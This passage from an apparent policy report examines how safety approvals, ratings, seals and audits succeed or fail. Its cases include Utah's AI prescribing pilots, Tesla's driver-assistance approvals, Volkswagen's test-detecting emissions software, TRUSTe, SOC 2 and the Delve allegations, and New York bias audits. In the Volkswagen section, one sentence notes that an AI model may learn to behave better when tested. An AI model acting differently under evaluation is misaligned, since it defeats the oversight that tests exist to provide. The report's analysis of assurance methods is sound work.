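| True error rate | Chance of a case in 100 patients | Chance of a case in 500 patients | Patients needed for a 95% chance |
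|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | About 30,000 |

The review should therefore catch common mistakes, such as repeatedly treating another skin condition as acne, but will probably miss rare ones. These figures also assume that physicians recognise every error they see. If they overlook half, which automation bias makes quite possible, 500 clean reviews would rule out only error rates above 1.2%.

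The weekly samples add evidence slowly. Suppose the AI treats 200 new patients a week, physicians check 20 of them, and one prescription in 1,000 is seriously wrong. A serious error would then happen about every five weeks, but the sample would include one only about every 50 weeks, nearly the whole length of the pilot.

Some harms would not appear in the reviews. A physician reviewing a prescription can see that the AI chose a poor treatment, but not that the patient later reacted badly to a reasonable one. The FDA warned in 2014 that some over-the-counter acne products could cause rare but life-threatening allergic reactions. To learn about such reactions, Nolla would have to follow up with patients or rely on them to report back.

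These limits seem acceptable for acne creams, because serious harm is unlikely and some patients would otherwise wait a long time to see a doctor or go untreated. But the same 500 reviews would not justify letting the AI prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects.

An earlier Utah pilot covers more serious medicines. Since January 2026, Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% after that. If all 250 are correct, that rules out an error rate above about 1.2% for that class. Deseret News (2026) reports Doctronic's statement that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99% of 500 urgent care cases. Planning treatment in urgent care is a different task from deciding whether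 someone should stay on a blood-pressure pill.

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state with concerns about the renewal pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent the next day. If either pilot ends without a reported injury, Utah will have to decide whether to extend it. That decision would be much better informed if the state published how many prescriptions physicians reviewed, how many they changed, and how many patients anyone contacted afterwards.

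## Cars: ratings, approval and driver assistance

American car makers certify their own new models as meeting federal safety standards, including those for brakes, lights and crash protection. They do not need anything like the FDA's clearance before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, can test cars afterwards, investigate suspected defects and order recalls.

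In Europe, a manufacturer submits a vehicle or component to the authority of one EU country before sales begin. If it meets the rules, the authority issues a type approval, which normally lets the manufacturer sell every vehicle of that type throughout the EU. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 type approvals a year.

A recent American case shows how much self-certification leaves to the manufacturer. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no permanently fitted steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that they met all applicable federal standards. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit that day, partly to learn how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply. A passenger who hears that the car meets "all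 applicable standards" cannot tell how many standards Tesla considered applicable.

The two systems also examine driver-assistance software differently. When Tesla released its Autopilot software in 2015, no US federal standard covered systems that steer while a driver supervises. An American Tesla's certification therefore provided no evidence about Autopilot's safety, and NHTSA could act only if it found a safety defect. Europe now has a rule for such systems, UN Regulation 171, which covers how the car drives and how it checks that the driver is paying attention.

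### The Autopilot investigation

Autopilot keeps a set distance from the car in front and steers within a lane, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises the agency's investigation of 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 of them because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. The other 467 fell into three groups:

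- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 111, the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering and the car left the road.
- In 145, the car left the road on a slippery surface.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and involved foreseeable misuse of the system. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. An attentive driver would seldom need that long to brake.

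NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged confidence by controlling so much of the driving and being so easy to switch on, but did too little to keep drivers attentive. The agency described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. This is almost exactly what this report means by false confidence, although NHTSA inferred it mainly from crashes and vehicle tests. The crash counts do not show that Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving. That comparison requires the number of miles driven with and without Autopilot, which NHTSA asked Tesla to supply in May 2024.

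In December 2023, Tesla recalled all of the roughly two million cars concerned and sent them a software update. The update enlarged the warnings on some models, checked drivers' attention more strictly near traffic lights and just after they switched Autopilot on, and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It also added a simpler way to start Autopilot, meant to make it more obvious when the steering had switched off. But owners of the recalled cars had to turn on this simpler method themselves, and could turn it off even while driving.

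NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately began to examine whether the update worked. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars, spread across all three groups, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how far the updated cars had driven. A test by NHTSA's engineers was more informative. When the camera that watches the driver was covered, they could not find any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

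By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure how many inattentive drivers look up because of the update. An owner might still take it to mean that Tesla had nearly solved the problem.

### The name or the approval?

No American authority had approved Autopilot before Tesla released it, so an approval cannot have caused these drivers' false confidence, unless they wrongly assumed there was one. The case is therefore weak evidence that early assurance misleads people. If anything, it shows that people can trust a product far too much without any assurance.

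Many people blame drivers' overconfidence in Autopilot on its name. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, giving them each system's name but not its maker. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Some drivers probably recognised Autopilot from the news, but the survey is still fairly good evidence that the name matters, since respondents had no test result or approval to judge by.

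A second IIHS survey, published in 2022, suggests that the name is only part of the explanation. The IIHS asked roughly 600 regular users of three systems whether they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, although none of the cars were self-driving.

| System | Hands-free driving allowed | Users comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| Cadillac Super Cruise | Yes, on mapped roads | 53% |
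| Tesla Autopilot | No | 42% |
| Nissan and Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | No | 12% |

If the name were the main cause, Autopilot should have come first, and ProPILOT Assist should not have been so far behind. Perhaps people judge these systems mostly by what the car does, and a car that lets them take their hands off the wheel seems to be driving itself. The three groups of owners also differed in other ways, and people who already wanted a self-driving car may have chosen a Cadillac or a Tesla.

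California's regulator ruled that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly described cars that could not drive themselves, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The second name referred to Tesla's more advanced system, which also handles city streets. The judge in the case, quoted by Electrek (2026), wrote of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The department softened the penalty and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot". Tesla, which had used the name for more than ten years, did so and avoided suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The decision settled whether the wording was lawful and did not establish how many drivers it led to stop watching the road.

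RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's Autopilot in 2015, so drivers in Europe had an official approval to go on as well as the product's name. A year later, RDW's spokeswoman worried that the name could mislead people. Fortune's *Why This European Agency That Vetted Tesla's Autopilot Is Concerned* (2016) reports that her concerns did not extend to the system itself.

Separating the two effects would require an experiment. Researchers could give drivers the same car, vary the system's name and whether drivers are told that a regulator approved it, and record how long they look away from the road.

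### Rating what keeps drivers attentive

In March 2024, IIHS published ratings of how well 14 driver-assistance systems guard against misuse. It looked at whether a system monitors the driver's eyes and hands, how quickly its warnings escalate, and what it does if the driver never responds. IIHS rated one system, in a Lexus, acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Both of Tesla's systems were rated poor, but IIHS had tested software from before the recall, so those two ratings do not apply to updated cars.

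These ratings cover the safeguards, not how well a car steers, and a system that steers well but has poor safeguards may be the most dangerous kind. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, made the same distinction in 2020. It gave the Tesla Model 3 87 out of 100 for the assistance it provided but only 36 for keeping the driver engaged, a weakness that a single combined score could easily have hidden.

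Even good safeguards may work less well once drivers get used to them. In a September 2024 IIHS study, 14 people each drove a Tesla for a month. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention. As they learned how the system worked, they responded quickly enough to stop the warnings from escalating, but spent more of the time around each warning looking away or doing something else. A regulator who tested the system for a day with new drivers would have missed this change.

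It is also unclear how much safety these systems add. Automatic emergency braking prevents many crashes, but in 2024 IIHS found little evidence that cars which also steer themselves crash less often. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) quotes Jennifer Homendy, who heads the American accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, as calling such systems "convenience features rather than safety enhancements". She said this in March 2026, after an inquiry into two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free system.

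### The Dutch approval of 2026

Ten days after Homendy's remarks, RDW approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, for Dutch roads. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) reports that the approval covered software version 2026.3.6 and involved more than 400 requirements. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, even in cities, if they keep watching the road.

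FSD goes beyond what the EU's common rules allow, so RDW approved it under an exemption for new technology. This approval is valid only in the Netherlands until EU countries vote on it, although other countries can accept it sooner. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit that campaigns for safer roads, reported that Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had accepted the approval by 12 June. Finland's Traficom (2026) was still assessing how safe the system would be in Finnish conditions.

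RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe to data from recent Teslas without it. This is much more than anyone had to do before Tesla released Autopilot in the United States.

But outsiders cannot check most of it, because RDW treats much of what manufacturers supply as commercially sensitive. In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW safety statistics that independent researchers called misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it, and said it had verified how Tesla collected the European data and had run its own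 tests. If so, the disputed statistics may not have affected the approval, but outsiders cannot verify RDW's account.

RDW also changed its wording. It first called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems" because the car monitors its driver so strictly. After the June debate, it called FSD "at least as safe", a more modest claim. RDW published no figures to support either claim. ETSC wrote to ministers that month that nobody had publicly shown that the system improves safety, or that drivers would stay attentive over months of ordinary use. ETSC also asked who would investigate if something went wrong. Europe has no independent body like Homendy's, and careful approval before sale does not replace one.

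After the approval, RDW required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. By the time of RDW's June explanation, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with no "relevant incidents". Fatal crashes are too rare for that distance to show much about their rate. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion kilometres driven, so about 0.12 deaths would be expected in 24 million kilometres of ordinary driving. By the 3/*n* rule, a record with no deaths over that distance rules out only a rate above 125 per billion kilometres, about 25 times the average.

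Ruling out a death rate worse than average would take about 600 million kilometres without a death. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND made the same calculation for American driverless cars in 2016 and got 275 million miles. At the early Dutch rate, driving 600 million kilometres would take several years. Approval across the EU would produce the evidence much faster, which is an argument for starting early. But it would also expose many more people to any fault before anyone had enough evidence to detect it.

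The Swedish Transport Administration wanted the EU to reject FSD unless Tesla removed the software's ability to exceed speed limits (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). At a meeting in May that ended without a vote, Nordic officials also asked whether FSD's name misled consumers, according to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*.

In November, RDW approved changes on both points at Tesla's request. The software may now exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). On a 50 km/h road, that lowers the maximum from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. RDW says the system's new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, will appear on the car's display, in the manual and in all other driver information. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), EU countries might vote on the system as early as 15 December.

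The November changes are evidence for both sides. Objections from other countries seem to have improved a product already on sale, as supporters of an early start would hope. But for nearly seven months, an officially approved system could drive at one and a half times the speed limit, which few people would have expected approval to allow.

American regulators were investigating FSD throughout this period. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 2.4 million cars and examines whether the system detects poor camera visibility and warns the driver. According to ETSC, the agency recently escalated this investigation and is also investigating FSD running red lights. RDW points out that the American and European versions of the software differ, so faults in one may not exist in the other. By the same reasoning, a good safety record for one version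 would be weak evidence about the safety of the other.

### A car that recognised its test

Approval before sale can also fail completely when the manufacturer cheats, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. American regulators check emissions, though not crash safety, before a car goes on sale, so these cars had official certificates in both the United States and Europe.

Official emissions tests took place in a laboratory, where the car's driven wheels turned on rollers, its steering wheel barely moved, and its speed followed a published pattern. Volkswagen wrote software that used signs like these to detect a test and turn the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the software turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. After the US Environmental Protection Agency exposed the scheme in September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about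 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The laboratory measurements were accurate, and repeating them would only have produced more passes. The fraud came to light because the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road. In 2014 the university's engineers reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. In 2017 the EU began requiring road tests for new types of car. These tests are harder for a car's software to detect because traffic, weather and routes vary.

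As with the PIP implants, the certificates did harm by reassuring the authorities, not by making users careless. The people who breathed the fumes had not chosen the cars. Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the cars' excess emissions up to that year would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States.

Volkswagen's engineers had to deliberately write software to cheat emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to behave better in tests without its developer intending or noticing it.

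### Five stars and "the safest car"

A company can also exaggerate a valid result. In October 2018, after the Model 3 earned five stars in every category of NHTSA's crash tests, Tesla announced that the car had the lowest probability of injury of any the agency had tested. NHTSA's lawyers told Tesla to stop making such claims and referred the matter to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising. Tesla replied that it had used NHTSA's own data.

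The dispute was about scope. In the frontal test, the car hits a fixed wall at 56 km/h, which is like a head-on crash with an identical car. When two cars of different weights collide and stay together, the change in speed of the first is

Δ*v*₁ = *v* × *m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂),

where *v* is the speed at which they approach each other, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses. If a 1,200 kg car and an 1,800 kg car each travel at 56 km/h, the lighter one changes speed by about 67 km/h and the heavier one by about 45. Two cars could do equally well against the wall and still protect their drivers very differently in this crash. NHTSA therefore allows comparisons of frontal ratings only between cars whose weights are within 250 pounds (about 113 kg) of each other.

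Tesla ignored that limit in its claim. The Model 3 had done extremely well in the tests and was probably very safe in a crash, but the tests could not show that it was the safest car. They also did not assess Autopilot, although a buyer who hears "safest car ever tested" could easily think they did.

### How crash-test ratings improved

Crash tests are the best example of a weak method that became a good one through use. When Euro NCAP published its first results in February 1997, it had tested only seven small car models. It crashed one car of each model into a barrier at 64 km/h and hit another from the side, which left out most of the ways people die on the road. All seven models were legal to sell, but the Rover 100 earned only one star. Volvo's S40 earned four stars that July, although manufacturers had complained that the criteria were so severe that no car ever would.

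Euro NCAP has since tightened its tests repeatedly. In 2009 it began to combine protection for adults, children and pedestrians with crash-avoidance technology in one rating. It later added tests of automatic braking, and in 2020 a crash test with a moving barrier that also shows how much damage a car would do to the one it hits. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, although Fiat had hardly changed the design. Its rating fell because the standard had risen, so a star rating means little without its year.

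Researchers could check these ratings against real crashes. In 2002, Lie and Tingvall compared injuries in Swedish collisions between two cars. People in cars with three or four stars were about 30% less likely to suffer a serious or fatal injury than those in cars with two stars or no rating, though the ratings showed no clear link to minor injuries. Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall reported in 2010 that the risk of death was 68% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, give or take 32 percentage points. Tingvall had chaired Euro NCAP, so he was not a neutral judge of its ratings, but American studies point in the same direction. IIHS found that drivers of cars with its best rating in a frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with its worst rating.

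These comparisons show that highly rated cars protect people better, but not how much of the improvement the ratings caused. Five-star cars tend to be newer, and European law also began to require stricter crash tests in 1998. Manufacturers clearly respond to ratings, but not always as testers hope. In 2012, IIHS introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Four years later, it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had top ratings on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the side that IIHS rated. IIHS then started to rate the passenger's side too, and manufacturers improved it.

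Car safety raters have advantages that assessors of AI seldom have. Police and hospitals record road deaths, so researchers can check whether the star ratings are accurate, and the forces in a crash change little from year to year. A car's structure also protects people whatever they believe about it, whereas Autopilot is safe only if the driver stays vigilant.

Still, Euro NCAP could not have waited for proof that its stars predicted deaths, because testing this required several years of collisions involving cars it had already rated. Lie and Tingvall's results from such collisions suggest that the early stars, which manufacturers had attacked as unreasonable, were useful from the start.

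## Checklists, seals and compliance reports

Researchers could check crash-test stars against deaths on the road. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) ran a similar check on TRUSTe, which issued the best-known privacy seal on the early web, and the seal did much worse than the stars. Of 924 popular websites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of more than half a million popular sites without it.

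The site ratings came from SiteAdvisor, and Edelman served on that company's advisory board. Its software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware. TRUSTe's rules restricted neither spam nor spyware. They mostly concerned privacy policies, so a site could keep every promise it made to TRUSTe and still send its users large amounts of spam. Edelman responds that users treated the seal as a sign of general good conduct. If so, part of the bad result reflects another expectation gap.

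TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both statements could be true without contradicting the study. A 12% failure rate doesn't show whether TRUSTe failed the right applicants, and a bad site that improves its privacy policy may still be worse than an average site that never applied.

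### Who applies for a seal

Edelman explains the result by adverse selection, in which an offer mostly attracts the people whom the one making it least wants. For example, a health insurer that charges everyone the same price tends to attract people who expect to be ill. A famous shop gains little from a seal, but a site that makes money from spyware gains a lot, so a certifier that rejects few applicants will end up with a disproportionate number of spyware sites.

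For a seal to be good news, the certifier has to give it to good sites more often than to bad ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones did.

A seal can fail this condition even if the check behind it works. In the worked example, every developer had to take the check. Suppose instead that it is voluntary, and that half of the 200 developers with defective tools apply, but only a quarter of the 800 with sound ones. The check still catches half of the defective tools and fails 10% of the sound ones, so it certifies 50 defective and 180 sound tools. About 21.7% of certified tools are then defective, slightly more than the 20% among all tools, because a third of the applicants had defective tools.

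TRUSTe also had little reason to be strict, since it charged members up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from a refusal. It relied mainly on sites' own assessments. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required any member to change anything. BBBOnLine, a rival seal program, examined each applicant in more detail. Only 3 of the 287 BBBOnLine members that Edelman examined were untrustworthy, although with so few sites, chance could explain the difference from uncertified ones. But the process was slow, few sites joined, and BBBOnLine eventually stopped accepting applications for its privacy seal.

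Sites should stop paying for a worthless seal once users learn to ignore it, but Edelman suggests that many users learn slowly. TRUSTe's first members were reputable, and later members could benefit from that reputation. Edelman judged sites by their behavior at the time of the study and found that none of the 28 members from January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members from January 2006.

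In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had told the public it recertified members every year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let members describe it as a non-profit after it became for-profit. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. The order, which the FTC (2015) made final the following March, bars the company from misrepresenting how it certifies members. Bailey (2014), in *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers*, quotes the agency's view that "seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers". The experiments on AI labels support that view only in part, but site operators evidently thought the seal was worth thousands of dollars a year.

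### What SOC 2 and ISO 42001 cover

Companies that buy AI products usually ask the seller for a SOC 2 report. An accountancy firm examines the controls that protect the seller's systems and customer data, such as restricting who can log in to the servers and promptly closing the accounts of staff who leave. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over several months, and lists each test with its result.

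To earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company needs an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, and a process for assessing risks and effects on the public. The standard lists possible controls, and the company decides which apply and justifies leaving out the rest. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

| Document | What the assessor examines | Evidence about the AI's answers |
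|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 1 | Design of controls on one date | Usually none |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Operation of controls over several months | Usually none |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company's system for managing AI | Indirect |

An ISO auditor might confirm that a company measured how often its AI scan reader missed bleeds and compared the result with a rate the company itself had chosen as acceptable. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't show whether the chosen rate is acceptable for patients.

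The company being audited normally chooses and pays the auditor. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a site about compliance, points out that if the report is wrong, much of the harm falls on the customer who asked for it. That customer should want a demanding auditor, but the company has no reason to hire one if the customer's purchasing office checks only that a report exists.

### The accusations against Delve

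Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies get SOC 2 reports and similar certificates quickly. In March 2026 a former client, writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* that the company drafted auditors' conclusions before anyone had reviewed the evidence, supplied customers with minutes of board meetings that never took place, and referred customers to audit firms that signed whatever they received. Much of the case rests on leaked reports. According to a summary quoted in the forum thread *Delve removed from Y Combinator*, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports had identical text.

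Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that the minutes and policies are templates for customers to edit. It also argues that reports share wording because companies adopt the same standard controls.

That last argument is partly right. SOC 2 reports contain a lot of standard language, and two well-run companies could easily have the same controls. Identical text would be much harder to explain in the parts that describe a particular company or record what the auditor found there. It would also matter a great deal if the conclusions were written before the evidence existed. To settle this, readers would need to compare the reports themselves rather than rely on a single percentage.

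In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, was more apologetic, writing that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve offered customers free new audits, dropped some audit firms from its network and stopped all automation involving auditors' work. It also accused the anonymous critic of buying its product under false pretences to steal data. Even if true, that accusation has no bearing on whether the reports were accurate. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Inc. names three clients that announced they were moving to rivals.

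DeepDelver's account of being a customer is almost as revealing as the accusations, if it is accurate. Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 once the client mentioned a competitor. The client could publish a web page listing its security measures before doing any of the work, and says the page helped it win business. Buyers who saw the page apparently didn't ask for more. The client wanted to finish quickly, so it adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them, and reassured itself that better-known companies used Delve too.

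DeepDelver also recalls Delve saying that it had never failed an audit. If that was true, passing was no evidence of good security, because an audit that nobody fails cannot distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

### LiteLLM's certificates and its malware

The story became better known because of an attack on LiteLLM, one of Delve's customers. LiteLLM makes open-source software that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. TechInformed found that LiteLLM's website advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and certification to ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled this earlier certification work.

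On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that contained code for stealing passwords and access keys. The versions were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, an already compromised security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its development process. The attack did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software.

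One victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed a major data breach. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* reports at least four class actions against the company. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, one suit also names Delve and LiteLLM's maker as defendants. The suit's claims are allegations, and they do not establish that Delve's reports were false or had anything to do with the breach.

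There is little reason to think they did. An auditor with no connection to Delve could have examined LiteLLM's controls carefully and found them in order, with no way of knowing that attackers would later take over a respected security tool. A strict audit might have led LiteLLM to isolate that tool from the passwords used to publish its software, which would have helped, but nobody has shown that an audit would have had this effect. Customers could still have misread the certificates. A genuine SOC 2 report is evidence about controls during a past period, but many people probably take it to mean that the software is safe to install today.

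LiteLLM then started again with a different compliance company. Dholakia promised new certification with independent auditors in *LiteLLM + Vanta*, and LiteLLM later announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that the new report was finished.

### Fraud is a different problem

SOC 2 is a mature technique in most respects, with published criteria, qualified assessors and professional rules on independence, although nobody seems to have measured how many bad companies it catches. If the accusations against Delve are true, the method failed because nobody applied it. Waiting for better methods would not have helped, since a dishonest firm can fake a good audit as easily as a poor one. The remedies are inspections of audit firms, penalties and liability. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that liability may currently fall on the companies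 that relied on flawed certificates.

TRUSTe missed reviews it had promised to conduct, and the FTC could prove this by comparing the promise with the record. Its loose criteria probably did more to let untrustworthy sites in, but they broke no promise.

An immature method makes fraud harder to detect. Another auditor can repeat a test of a company's password rules. But if an assessor claims that a chatbot is "aligned with human values" and no agreed test exists, an invented assessment may look much like an honest one.

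### New York's bias audits

New York City has tried to make audits compulsory. Its 2021 law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The main result is an impact ratio:

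impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. An old American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply, although other laws against discrimination would apply. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees, so even a tool that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1.

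In 2024, Wright, Muenster and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators had searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some probably used no such tool and others may have decided that theirs did not influence decisions enough to be covered. The law leaves that judgement largely to the employer, and an outsider can't check it.

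An employer whose audit shows a bad ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit by publishing it, but risks only a small fine by withholding it. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers whose tools look fair. Averaging them would give too favourable a picture of hiring software in the city.

Enforcement did little to change this. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department responsible. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about such tools to the city's helpline, 75% did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

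This comparison is a rare measurement of how much an official check misses. If all 17 cases were real, the department caught about 6% of them. The comparison is not evidence that the audits made applicants too trusting, since few applicants can have seen one. If the law gave anyone false confidence, it was more likely people in government who believed somebody was now checking these tools.

### Why a good checklist can stop working

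Surgery is a better test of whether checklists help, because hospitals count deaths. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies.

In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported a trial of a surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world, with roughly 3,700 patients before it was introduced and 4,000 after. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of serious complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Governments and hospitals adopted the checklist quickly. Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it, and almost all reported very high rates.

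In 2014, Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital introduced a surgical checklist. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and chance could explain either change. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. The checklists may therefore have reduced deaths in Ontario, but by far less than the near-halving in the original study.

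The surgeon Lucian Leape thought the most likely explanation was that many teams had not really used the checklist, but had ticked the boxes because they had to report that they had completed it. Levy and colleagues saw this in 2012 when they watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital. No team completed every item on the pre-incision checklist, and the average was 4 out of 13, but hospital records showed that teams had completed it every time.

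Another explanation is that the 2009 study exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements could have contributed, and hospital staff knew they were being studied. Some of the hospitals were in poor countries and had more room to improve than Ontario's. But a later trial introduced the checklist to departments in two Norwegian hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The checklist probably helps when a hospital trains its staff and they want to use it, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

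Ontario's experience is a warning for AI that compulsory paperwork can fail even when the method behind it is good. If a regulator counts completed risk assessments, developers will complete them, but the count won't show whether the assessments do anything useful. To find out, someone has to watch a sample of the work, as Levy and colleagues did, or measure the harm that the assessments should prevent.

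### Reading the scope and repeating the test

Buyers can protect themselves a little by checking what a security certificate covers. In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Zorz (2026) interviews Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University, who studies security certificates. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, a laboratory tests a product against claims the vendor wrote. Bakhtina suggests that a purchasing manager spend the first hour finding the exact product and version, the assurance level, the tested configuration, and anything out of scope, though this may take a newcomer more than an hour.

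A buyer who relies on the certificate alone will miss vulnerabilities found after it was issued. In a 2024 analysis by Bakhtina's team, about six in ten of the vulnerabilities matched to certified products other than smartcards became public after the certification date. This doesn't mean that the laboratories did poor work, because people keep finding faults in a product for as long as they use it.

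AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, deals with the same problem by repeating the tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the joint certification with America's accountants, introduced the standard in 2025. It overlaps with SOC 2 but also requires technical tests of the agent itself, such as attempts to make it leak data or give harmful answers. A certificate lasts a year, but the certified company must have its agent retested every quarter to keep it. Testing quarterly instead of yearly cuts the average age of the evidence from six months to about six weeks, which matters for products that change every few weeks.

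The underwriting company also arranges insurance for certified agents, so it has a reason to care whether the certificates are right. TRUSTe had no such reason, and Edelman proposed making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes. That incentive is weaker for harms the policies exclude, and the company still wants plenty of customers.

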